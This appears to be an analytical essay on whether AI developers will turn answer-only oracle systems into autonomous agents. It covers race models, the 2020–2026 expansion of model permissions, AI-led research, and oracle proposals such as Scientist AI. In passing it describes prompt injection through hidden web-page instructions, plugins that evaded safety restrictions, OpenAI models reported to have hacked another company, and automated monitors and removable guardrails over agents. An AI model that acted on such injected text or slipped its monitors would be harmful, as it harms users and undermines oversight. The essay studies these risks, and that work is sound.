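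A useful oracle makes a prisoner's dilemma less likely. The formula above sets the value of not building at 0, but operators who don't build would still have their oracles. If an oracle is worth 70% as much as winning, and disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the boundary drops from a 10% chance of disaster to 3%. An operator that puts the chance of disaster above 3% then has no reason to ask for an agent design unless it expects a rival to.

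All of this depends on what operators believe. A commenter on the essay observed that the person in charge of a project may see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. That belief makes W enormous and raises the boundary. Others may misjudge the risk. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Several cities may compete to drag a wooden horse through their gates, but this doesn't prove that the horse is worth having. This distinction undermines the claim that operators *have* to ask for agents, but it provides less reassurance that they won't.

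Grace also questioned whether racing is the best response to a rival who is already racing. In one of her examples, the rival does no safety work, a careless AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In her model, the best response is to work only on safety and give up any chance of winning. An operator with an oracle could do something similar by asking it how to make agents safe and giving the answers to its rivals. How much this helps depends on enmity. Suppose the shared answers raise the chance that the rival's agent is safe from 0.6 to 0.9. If R is 0.2, the drug company's threshold rises only from 17% to 19%. If R is 0.8, the company does better not to ask for an agent design, even when it is certain that its rival will ask for one.

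### Leaders, laggards and what rivals can see

These games treat both sides as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which may be ahead. Each can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they care about it much less, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Intermediate levels of concern produce either a stag hunt or what the paper calls subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

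The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, so its hopeful conclusion needs some caution. That concern applies less to the subversion result, which is hardly hopeful. The laggard corresponds to Alexander's twenty-first team, but its motive isn't that it is less responsible by nature.

There is some experimental evidence that falling behind a rival makes people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a player earned more each round from unsafe development, whatever the other player did. Two unsafe players earned 2 points each per round, while two safe ones earned 1, so a player who thought only about the next round had no reason to be careful. But the danger built up over the whole race, and an unsafe player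 could lose everything at the end. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of keeping their winnings, which is less than 59 once the risk of losing them passes about 13%. The stakes were nothing like those of a real race, so this is better evidence about how people respond to falling behind than about how a government would.

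Real operators can also watch each other and change course, which a one-time choice doesn't allow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

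With the risk expressed as a single rate λ, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and the firms can't keep to the pace of safety research.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace are both stable.
- If λ is higher still, keeping pace is stable and racing isn't.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. Relative to their initial profits, two level firms get 0.40 each if both keep pace with safety and about 0.345 if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had kept racing. So the firms can be stuck in a race that neither likes or can end alone. In the first case, both earn more by racing, so they aren't stuck. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so everyone else may still want them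 to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their newest systems for a while. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the middle case, the firms can keep pace only if the delay is short enough or the risk is high enough to deter cheating by itself. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing more about rivals made things worse, because teams in that older model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. They learn only how close the race is, whereas firms that can respond can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is holding back.

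Operators of oracles would find this kind of checking very hard. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A rival might notice a new data centre, but it would have much more trouble noticing that the drug company had asked its oracle a different question, or that an engineer had written a wrapper that runs on the company's existing computers. In the starting case, the company refrains only while it thinks the chance that its rival will ask is below 17%, and it would need good evidence to be that confident about something it can't see.

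## How question-answering models were turned into agents, 2020 to 2026

Developers of large language models have faced a version of the drug company's choice since 2020, and they have publicly described much of what they did. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, the model could only return text. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Developers made this change by adding permissions one at a time, and most of the additions looked modest.

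### One more permission

The drug company's chemists might first ask to let the oracle search medical journals, so they no longer have to paste in articles. A month later somebody asks to let it run its own statistics, then read the trial records, then email suppliers. Each permission saves work, which people notice from the first day. The added risk looks small because the system has caused no trouble with the permissions it already has.

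Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes where this could end. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to narrow AI systems, and continued upgrades make some of those systems generally intelligent. People know the arrangement is risky, but by then it is profitable and they have built a lot around it. The chapter that Sotala was summarising adds that giving a system more control and making it more capable tend to blend into each other. When an upgraded AI takes over a job from people, it becomes more powerful and fewer people remain in the loop.

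Giving a machine more autonomy can seem to change little. Some military robots try to locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, suggests that soldiers who have come to trust such a robot could be seen as already carrying out its orders, so arming it would merely remove the formality of having a human pull the trigger. This is true only if the soldiers never overrule the robot, but an army that records how often they do may find that the number is small and conclude that the robot can fire without them.

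Risks can also come from combinations of permissions. A system that reads web pages may find a page with hidden instructions, which do little harm if the system has no secrets and can't send anything. If it can also read the trial records and send email, whoever wrote the page may be able to get the records. Suppose that no permission adds risk by itself, but that every pair adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious accident. The second permission adds 0.1 points, the tenth adds 0.9, and all ten together add 4.5. A safety officer who rejects anything that adds a full point or more would approve each of the ten separately but reject them as a package.

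The company could limit the total instead, but it would then have to refuse some permission that looks hardly worse than the last one it granted. A commenter on Steve Byrnes's essay in defence of oracles, who had quoted Sotala's chapter at length, imagined a company or government that has upgraded its AI for years and gained each time. Someone then asks it to forgo the next set of upgrades because they would turn the system into an autonomous general intelligence. The commenter expects the organisation to do everything in its power to argue that the system is still narrow AI, especially if a competitor would benefit from its restraint.

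This is a guess about motives, and the commenter doesn't cite a case. But the organisation would be well placed to win the argument, because it knows what its earlier upgrades earned, while the objector can offer only a prediction. It can also truthfully say that the next upgrade is much like the last.

Another reader asked Byrnes whether a voice assistant that can phone a hospital on request has crossed the line from oracle to agent. Byrnes said it definitely has, because he called anything that takes actions an agent. If an agent must also pursue a goal over many steps, the assistant is no longer an oracle but isn't yet an agent. The line between answering questions and acting is therefore fairly clear, but the danger is smallest there. Few people would object to an assistant that can phone a hospital. They might object to permissions granted later, but no clear line marks where those begin.

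### From text to a computer of its own

OpenAI sold GPT-3 through what it called a "text in, text out" interface: a customer's program sent some text and received a continuation. OpenAI said in June 2020 that the income would help pay for its research, and that controlling access would let it respond to misuse. Within a few weeks, somebody seems to have connected the model to a command line, where a computer carries out instructions it receives as text, and tried to make it run autonomously. OpenAI had provided only text, but commands are also text, so each customer was also an operator who could let the model act by running its output.

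In December 2021, OpenAI gave GPT-3 web access to make its answers more accurate. The resulting model, WebGPT, could search the web, follow links and quote passages from the pages it found. OpenAI acknowledged that following links could have side effects. It judged that the model was nowhere near capable enough to exploit them dangerously, but said the risk would grow with the model's capability. This closely fits the pattern of gradual widening, since OpenAI could measure the gain at once and expected the danger only from later models.

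In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, such as Expedia for travel and Instacart for groceries. OpenAI said that a language model on its own is limited to the information in its training data and can only produce text. With plugins, the model could look up current information, run calculations and use services on a person's behalf. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. The company therefore introduced them gradually and limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages.

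A week later, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a wrapper that asked GPT-4 to divide a goal into tasks and then worked through them. It attracted a great deal of attention, but it often got stuck repeating itself. Auto-GPT is good evidence that people will build a wrapper as soon as they can. It is also evidence that a wrapper adds little if the model can't keep track of a long task, so for a while the models' weakness limited the harm operators could do by rushing to build agents.

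Anthropic took a more general approach in October 2024, when it let Claude use an ordinary computer. Claude received screenshots and responded with cursor movements, clicks and typing. Anthropic reasoned that much modern work happens on computers, and that a model able to use software made for people would not need a special tool for each job. For safety, it also thought it better to introduce the ability while models needed only modest safeguards, so that it could start dealing with the problems before the stakes rose.

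This safety argument is sensible if developers use the time to solve the problems. But it can justify almost any expansion of a model's access, since today's models are always less dangerous than the ones developers expect next year. An operator who accepts it at every step will already have given its system broad access by the time a dangerous model arrives.

Coding agents followed in 2025. In February, Anthropic released Claude Code, which could read and edit files, run tests and use the command line. The company promised to keep the user in the loop at every step, and said that in early testing Claude Code had finished some tasks in one pass that would normally take a person more than 45 minutes. OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, that spring.

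In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined two earlier products, Operator and deep research. Operator could click and type on websites but was poor at long analysis. Deep research could read many sources and write a report but could not log in to a site or interact with it. OpenAI said that users had often given Operator tasks better suited to deep research, and that each product could make up for what the other lacked. The new agent had its own virtual computer and asked for permission before taking actions with real consequences, such as making a purchase.

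Developers often announced a restriction along with a new ability and relaxed it later, as in these examples:

| Restriction at release | Later change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms (March 2023) | Operator could fill in forms and order groceries (January 2025) |
| Claude Code asked before it edited files or ran most commands (February 2025) | Users could let it work without asking, within limits on files and network access (October 2025) |
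| Codex could not use the internet during a task (May 2025) | Users could switch on internet access (June 2025) |

The change to Claude Code was partly a safety measure. Anthropic said that constant approval requests slowed people down and led them to approve without paying attention, and that the new limits had cut requests by 84% in its own use. A firm limit on which files an agent can touch may well protect users better than approval requests they have stopped reading. But it also removes a person from most steps, and an operator can later widen the limit.

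Longer tasks add to this pressure. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses these measurements to compare two models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take a person twelve hours. A user can easily approve every command in a four-minute task, but doing so throughout a twelve-hour task uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

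### Usefulness and rivals

Nearly all the reasons in these announcements concern usefulness. The model would know more, finish more of the job, or need less help from the user. This supports the argument's second premise, that an agent is worth more to its operator than an oracle. But the announcements are also advertisements, so they are better evidence of what developers thought customers wanted than of all the developers' own motives.

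Investors and executives also wanted agents. In public, they rarely made *Superintelligence*'s argument about power. *Aren't AIs just tools?* quotes a January 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Microsoft, xAI and Google all promoted agents in the following months.

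Product announcements contain much less about rivals, though the timing suggests that rivals mattered. Operator came three months after Claude gained the ability to use a computer, and Codex came within three months of Claude Code. But companies with similar models would probably have discovered at about the same time that agents worked, even if they had ignored each other. Sotala had expected the risk of malfunctions to hold back established firms more than start-ups, which would use autonomous AI to overtake them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both young companies, which loosely fits this prediction.

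Anthropic's own output allows a rare comparison between using answers and using an agent. From 2023, its engineers could copy short pieces of code from chatbots into their own files, but Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

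This comparison supports the claim that people who carry out a machine's answers hold it back, but less strongly than it appears to, because the models also became much better at programming in those years, and a better chatbot would have raised output somewhat too. Anthropic adds that eight times as much code almost certainly does not mean eight times the productivity. The comparison shows fairly clearly that the company got little extra code from its early question-answering models, but it is weaker evidence of how much the company would get from a current model that could only answer questions.

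People also use agents for work that an oracle could do. When Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions by their main purpose, 14% were for planning or exploring and 13% produced analysis or prose. Someone who already has an agent has little reason to open a separate program to ask questions, so a developer's agent may take customers from the developer's answer-only product.

### Models that help to build their successors

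For the argument about operators, the most important use of these agents is in AI research. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* mentions two OpenAI researchers who reported in July 2025 that they had used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself. One wrote that they were working hard to automate their own job. Anthropic has since published figures on how far such automation has gone in its own work.

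Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic, compared with a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code existed. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast.

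Another experiment left more of the decisions to the model. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents had to close the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

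Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

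In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in a post about the pace of AI development. The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The definitions and shares below come from Mint.

| Level | Who does the work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |
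| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | People do most of the work | Less than 10% |

In February, the share that Claude led had been below 1%.

Anthropic reported these figures itself, and Claude helped produce them. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 groups. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in a task, both copies may make the same mistake. A rise from below 1% to 26% is probably too large to be only a grading error, but a difference of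 a few points is weak evidence of a real change.

OpenAI is also trying to automate its research and published an update in early September 2026, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How much faster research goes

An AI can do much of the work without making research much faster. Suppose Claude's 26% of the work used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none. By Amdahl's law, the company would work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If people also did the "collaborates" work, about 64%, in half the time, the factor would rise to 1/(0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4. The total therefore depends mostly on how much Claude speeds up work that people still direct closely, which the index doesn't measure. Experiments also need computing power, and freeing staff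 time doesn't add any.

Employees' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 survey of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and covers only earlier models, also warns that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But METR thought Anthropic's argument had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it.

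Other steps can limit the pace even if Claude leads a quarter of the work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. It also finds that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at judging which research is worth doing, so people still make most of those choices.

Experts disagree about how to interpret such progress. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that some regard AI used for research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Programmers have long used programs to write parts of other programs. That comparison was easier to defend in 2025, when people still typed most of the code, than after a year in which one developer handed most of it over to AI.

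Karnofsky predicted in 2011 that developers would take a system's advice on improving itself but would not give it open-ended authority to carry the advice out. He has been right about the authority so far, since nothing Anthropic measured had reached AL5. But he seems to have imagined people reading each suggestion, which nobody could do now. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checked all of them before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

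### Companies that wanted agents from the start

None of these companies had promised to build only oracles. In 2016, OpenAI released Universe, software for training AI to use a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Its 2018 charter committed it to artificial general intelligence, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was therefore trying to build agents several years before it had a question-answering model it could sell.

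The record is strong evidence that agents are tempting, because several companies spent a great deal to build them and customers bought them. It is much weaker evidence of what an operator would do after deciding to build only question-answering systems. An engineer at OpenAI who wanted to give a model web access had to show that it would help and that the risk was acceptable. An engineer at a company committed to oracles would also have to persuade colleagues to abandon the company's purpose, and might lose the argument at the first step, when the line between answering questions and acting was still easy to see.

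The agents also didn't come from an oracle's designs. People wrote the early wrappers and chose the training methods, and by the time Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, it was already working as an agent. So this history is evidence that operators will connect a question-answering model to tools, but it doesn't show whether they would ask an oracle for an agent design and build it. It does make the third premise more believable, since models that can speed up training code and run experiments evidently know a good deal about how to build AI. The models showed little sign of pushing for any of this. On its own, a language model answers a question and then does nothing until the next one, and people made each of the connections that let it do more.

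Ghaffary reports that by September 2026 several company leaders were calling for slower AI development, and that OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked another company. Those leaders wanted more time and better safeguards for their agents, and did not propose going back to systems that only answer questions. A much better test of whether operators are tempted to turn oracles into agents would be a developer that had publicly committed to oracles, could afford to build agents, and was losing customers to a rival that sold them.

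## Whether systems that only answer can earn enough

Whether a developer that sold only answers would lose its customers depends on how much more an agent is worth to them. Several researchers think the difference is small, or that society could do without it. Their proposals can support three separate claims:

- Systems that only answer are valuable, so people are much better off with them than without them.
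- They match agents, so a customer who could buy either has little reason to choose the agent.
- They remove the wish for an agent, so an operator who has one won't ask it for an agent design.

A system is valuable if it helps people on average, and it can survive in the market if enough customers like it. But to defeat the argument about operators, it has to satisfy nearly every operator. An oracle can meet some of these standards without meeting all of them. In the drug company's starting case, the oracle was worth 0.7 to the company and a safe agent 1, so the oracle was valuable but didn't match the agent. The company would still have kept to the oracle if it had trusted its rival, because an agent had only a 60% chance of being safe. In another case, an oracle might match agents at nearly all work and still leave a few operators wanting an agent.

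### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI can reach superintelligent levels without anyone building a general agent. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected developers to produce a growing collection of services, each delivering a limited result with limited time and resources. A translation service might become better than any human translator and know a great deal about history and engineering, but it would still only translate. Eventually the collection would cover almost any task people wanted done.

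The collection grows because some of the services help with AI research. Suppose the drug company needs a new service that predicts kidney damage. One research service could gather the data, another could train a model, and a third could test the model against old trials. Better research services make the next service cheaper to build, so AI technology as a whole keeps improving without any single machine rewriting itself.

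Drexler concludes that general agents offer "no compelling value", since customers pay for services and can get them without such an agent. He also claims that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that oversight need not slow research, because people can guide and monitor it from outside the fastest part of the process. Anthropic's practice in 2026 partly fits this description, since people there see very few of its agents' decisions. But code review is a bottleneck at the company, which suggests that people avoid slowing the work only where they have stopped checking each step.

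Scott Alexander found much of Drexler's case convincing in his 2019 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex. He compared services to the machines that took over physical work. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers did better by building the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

Alexander also had doubts, because some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense from many fields. Drexler answers that a system with broad knowledge can still be a service. Alexander wondered, too, whether agents might be easier to train than services, in which case developers could build them first without noticing, and whether a system that decides for itself what to read and whom to ask will eventually give better answers.

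His main objection was economic. He imagined an AI that studies how people have made paperclips and gives its plans to a person, who reviews them and makes paperclips 10% more effectively. An agent would do better, so he expected pressure to build one eventually. He wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed, and he reached no firm conclusion about who was right.

The comparison with cars and cranes is weaker now than when Alexander made it. He pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different systems and saw no reason to write one that did both. A year later, GPT-3 could translate, write essays and produce simple programs after a single training run. Developers now sell one general model for thousands of tasks and turn it into an agent by adding tools, so they don't have to assemble general ability from separate parts.

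Drexler could reply that people still buy these models to do limited jobs. A programmer gives Claude Code a task, and it stops when the task is done. Drexler counts agents as one class of service, so a coding agent fits his account quite well. But for the same reason, his account is little help to a developer who sells only answers. A service that ran the drug company's laboratory for a week would still be an agent, even though its task was limited.

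Operators can also chain together services that only answer. Suppose one round of the drug company's planning uses eight services. Each takes a minute, and an employee then needs half an hour to read the result and pass it on. The round takes just over four hours, but the services run for only eight minutes of it. A program that passed the results along would make the round 31 times as fast. Dividing the work among more services may make each one easier to control, but it also adds handovers, so operators gain more by removing the people who make them.

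Drexler argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent that maximises one goal. He is right that a chain of services that stops once it has found a treatment is much less worrying than a machine with an open-ended mandate. But some operators would prefer the open-ended machine. An investor who cares about money rather than any particular product would have a use for a system that earns as much as possible, by whatever means, with hardly any supervision. Separate services do not do this unless somebody joins them together.

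Drexler doesn't claim that people will stop wanting agents. He warns that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to develop, and he expects strongly self-modifying agents to become less useful even as they become easier to build. Whether operators have a financial reason to build one depends on which change is faster. Suppose such an agent would add $100 million to an operator's earnings but cost $1 billion to build, so nobody builds it. If better services reduce the gain to $1 million and the cost to $100,000, the agent is worth a hundredth as much but is now profitable to build.

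According to Alexander, Drexler assumes that somebody will eventually build a self-improving agent, if only for fun, and hopes that people will have superintelligent services by then to detect and contain it. This may be a good reason to develop services first, even if operators stay interested in agents, but it depends on the services being strong enough when the agent arrives.

### A predictor without goals

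*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that is much closer to an oracle. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has since turned to AI safety. The paper calls the system Scientist AI because it is designed to explain the world without trying to change it, and the system has two main parts.

The first part, the world model, generates theories about what causes what. It keeps many theories at once and weights each by how simple it is and how well it predicts the data. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

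The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability that Y is true. Ideally, it would ask what each theory T predicts and average the results, using the weight that T has earned from the data D:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose the drug company asks whether a compound will slow kidney damage. One theory has a weight of 0.6 and gives the compound an 80% chance. Another has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 20%, and a third has a weight of 0.1 and gives it 10%. The weighted average is 0.48 + 0.06 + 0.01, or 55%. A real question would involve far too many theories to add up, so a neural network learns to approximate the average.

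The system also distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true". If a supplier writes that a compound is safe, the system looks for the best explanation of that statement, which might be that the compound is safe or that the supplier wants to sell it. Bengio and his co-authors hope this will let them train the system on human writing without teaching it to imitate the writers.

Proponents of Scientist AI argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but it could act only by reporting a probability. Each consistent question has one correct probability, so in principle the system could not choose an answer based on the effects it would have. It would keep no memory between questions, and its training would never reward it for what happens after people read its answers.

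It can propose experiments too. An experiment is informative if the theories disagree about its result. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both give a test a 50% chance of success, the result can't help the company choose between them. If one gives it 90% and the other 10%, the expected gain in information is

H(result) − average H(result | theory) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

where H measures uncertainty. The company started with one bit of uncertainty about which theory was right, so on average the test removes about half of it.

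To find such experiments, the system would train on simulated results:

1. Pick a candidate experiment.
2. Pick a theory, choosing likelier theories more often.
3. Work out what result the experiment might give if the theory were true.

After many repetitions, one network learns to estimate how informative an experiment would be, and another learns to propose informative experiments more often. A separate check rejects dangerous or unethical experiments. People then run an experiment that passes and add its result to the data.

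This is good evidence that an answer-only system could be valuable in science, since it can direct a long search without having a goal in the world. It is weaker evidence that such a system matches agents, because the company's chemists still have to run each test. The most informative experiment also isn't necessarily the one that leads to a product soonest, so a company in a hurry may want to ask for something else.

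Scientist AI could also check an agent's actions in advance. It would estimate the probability that an action violates some reasonable reading of the safety rules, and the operator's software would block the action if the probability were too high. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the checking system must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

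A developer of such a system could earn money from companies that use agents, instead of competing with them. But its income would then depend on agents being common, and a good check makes an agent more attractive to its operator. Suppose the drug company's agent had a 60% chance of being safe, and the check raised that to 80%. Asking for an agent would then be worth 0.8 to the company and keeping to its oracle at most 0.7, so the company would ask for an agent even if it were certain that its rival would not. That may be sensible if the check works as well as the company thinks, but an operator that overestimated the check would do the same.

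### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* puts LawZero's initial funding at $40 million, all from philanthropists. Bengio estimates that training a model to compete with the largest commercial ones would cost billions of dollars, so this funding would cover at most about 2% of the cost.

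Its main result by late 2026 is theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. They expect very few of the possible predictors to do this, and the training doesn't reward any of them for it. They list the requirements for a method of separating claims from facts in the training data, but they haven't supplied a finished method.

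LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind its safety argument. It says that the argument covers neither deliberate misuse nor larger systems that use the predictor to act. Both omissions matter here, because an operator who wants an agent would be using an honest predictor for a purpose the safety case leaves out.

LawZero's list of research in late 2026 included only one experiment, which tested existing language models rather than Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. This may help researchers find out whether a model can detect that it is in training, but LawZero hasn't yet shown how a Scientist AI would compare with an ordinary model in accuracy or cost.

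Bengio expects his design to do well on both. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a system trained to find out what is true might be more capable than current models. Wiblin replied that AI companies would presumably be investing in the idea if that were so. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing to consider a different method. Their lack of interest is therefore weak evidence against his design, but his own expectation is also weak evidence for it until someone builds the system.

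### Asking Scientist AI for an agent

Suppose LawZero succeeds, and an operator owns an honest and very capable predictor that returns only probabilities. The operator could still use it to find an agent design. They could have another program write 10,000 candidate designs, ask the predictor how likely each is to work, and build the one with the highest probability. The same method would work for plans, medicines or weapons.

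One of the three uses that Bengio and his co-authors proposed for Scientist AI in 2025 was to help people find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how. They had good reason to prefer an honest predictor for this work, because an untrusted agent might hide flaws in its successor's design. But the predictor would need a great deal of information about what makes an agent work.

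Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could use a wrapper to turn the predictor into an agent. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI refuse dangerous requests, and add that people will need laws and treaties as well. The refusals could be very effective against customers, but would be less so against an operator who controls both copies. Bengio told Wiblin that somebody could simply remove the guardrail.

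In the same interview, Bengio said that the world was demanding agents, and that LawZero's next step after a guardrail was to design an agentic Scientist AI. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would choose what to do based on those estimates. This design is very close to Karnofsky's Google Maps AGI with Tallinn's loop around it.

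LawZero is probably the closest example so far of a developer that set out to build an oracle and then faced demand for agents. It has no shareholders and no answer-only product losing customers to a rival, yet it plans to build an agent. That counts against the claim that a good predictor removes the desire for an agent. But Bengio wants the agent to have the same kind of safety guarantees as the predictor, and LawZero says it is still researching how to achieve this. If he succeeds, LawZero's system will no longer be limited to giving answers, but it may keep much of the safety that limit was meant to provide.

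### Leaving out one of three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would limit AI systems by how they combine autonomy, generality and capability (how well a system performs its tasks). He discusses these properties in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*.

| Properties | Example | What Aguirre proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions | Allow; among the least problematic |
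| Generality only | A small language model | Allow; among the least problematic |
| Capability only | AlphaGo | Allow; among the least problematic |
| Two of the three | A capable, general oracle | Allow, but work hard to manage the risks |
| All three, at or above the human level | AGI or superintelligence | Exclude |

Max Tegmark, another physicist and a co-founder of the institute, supports a similar programme of tool AI. Aguirre also cites work by Tegmark and others on mathematically proving properties of a program, such as that a person can always shut it down. Today programmers can prove only simple properties of short programs, but Aguirre hopes that AI will make such proofs possible for more complex properties and programs, including wrappers.

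Under this scheme, an oracle lacks only one property of the excluded kind of system, autonomy, which is also the easiest to add. Researchers would have to invent a new method to make AlphaGo general, but an operator may need only a wrapper to make a capable, general oracle autonomous. A proof that one wrapper always stops on command wouldn't prevent the operator from using a different one.

Aguirre argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there, because society has barely begun to use the AI it already has, and biologists and chemists could achieve a great deal with better tools. He admits that some cures would take longer and considers this a real loss. But he thinks that humanity can wait until it knows how to build more powerful systems safely, and that nearly everyone would still get the benefits.

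He doesn't measure the loss. But if most of the delay in developing a treatment comes from steps nobody can speed up, such as clinical trials, answer-only systems could still give patients most of the benefit.

Customers may still abandon oracles for agents, even when oracles are better for society. Suppose an oracle gives each customer $90 of benefit and an agent gives $100, and each costs its seller $15 per customer to provide. The agent also does an average of $20 of damage per customer to other people. Society then gains $75 from each oracle customer and $65 from each agent customer. But if the agent's price is $20, its customer gains $80. To match that, the oracle's seller would have to charge no more than $10, which is less than the $15 cost of providing it.

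The oracle's seller therefore goes out of business, even though its product keeps 90% of the direct benefit and is better for society overall. If the law made the agent's seller pay for the damage, that seller would have to charge at least $35, leaving its customer no more than $65 ahead. The oracle's seller could then win the customer at any price between $15 and $25. Such a law would be hard to apply, because much of the expected damage may come from rare disasters that nobody knows how to price.

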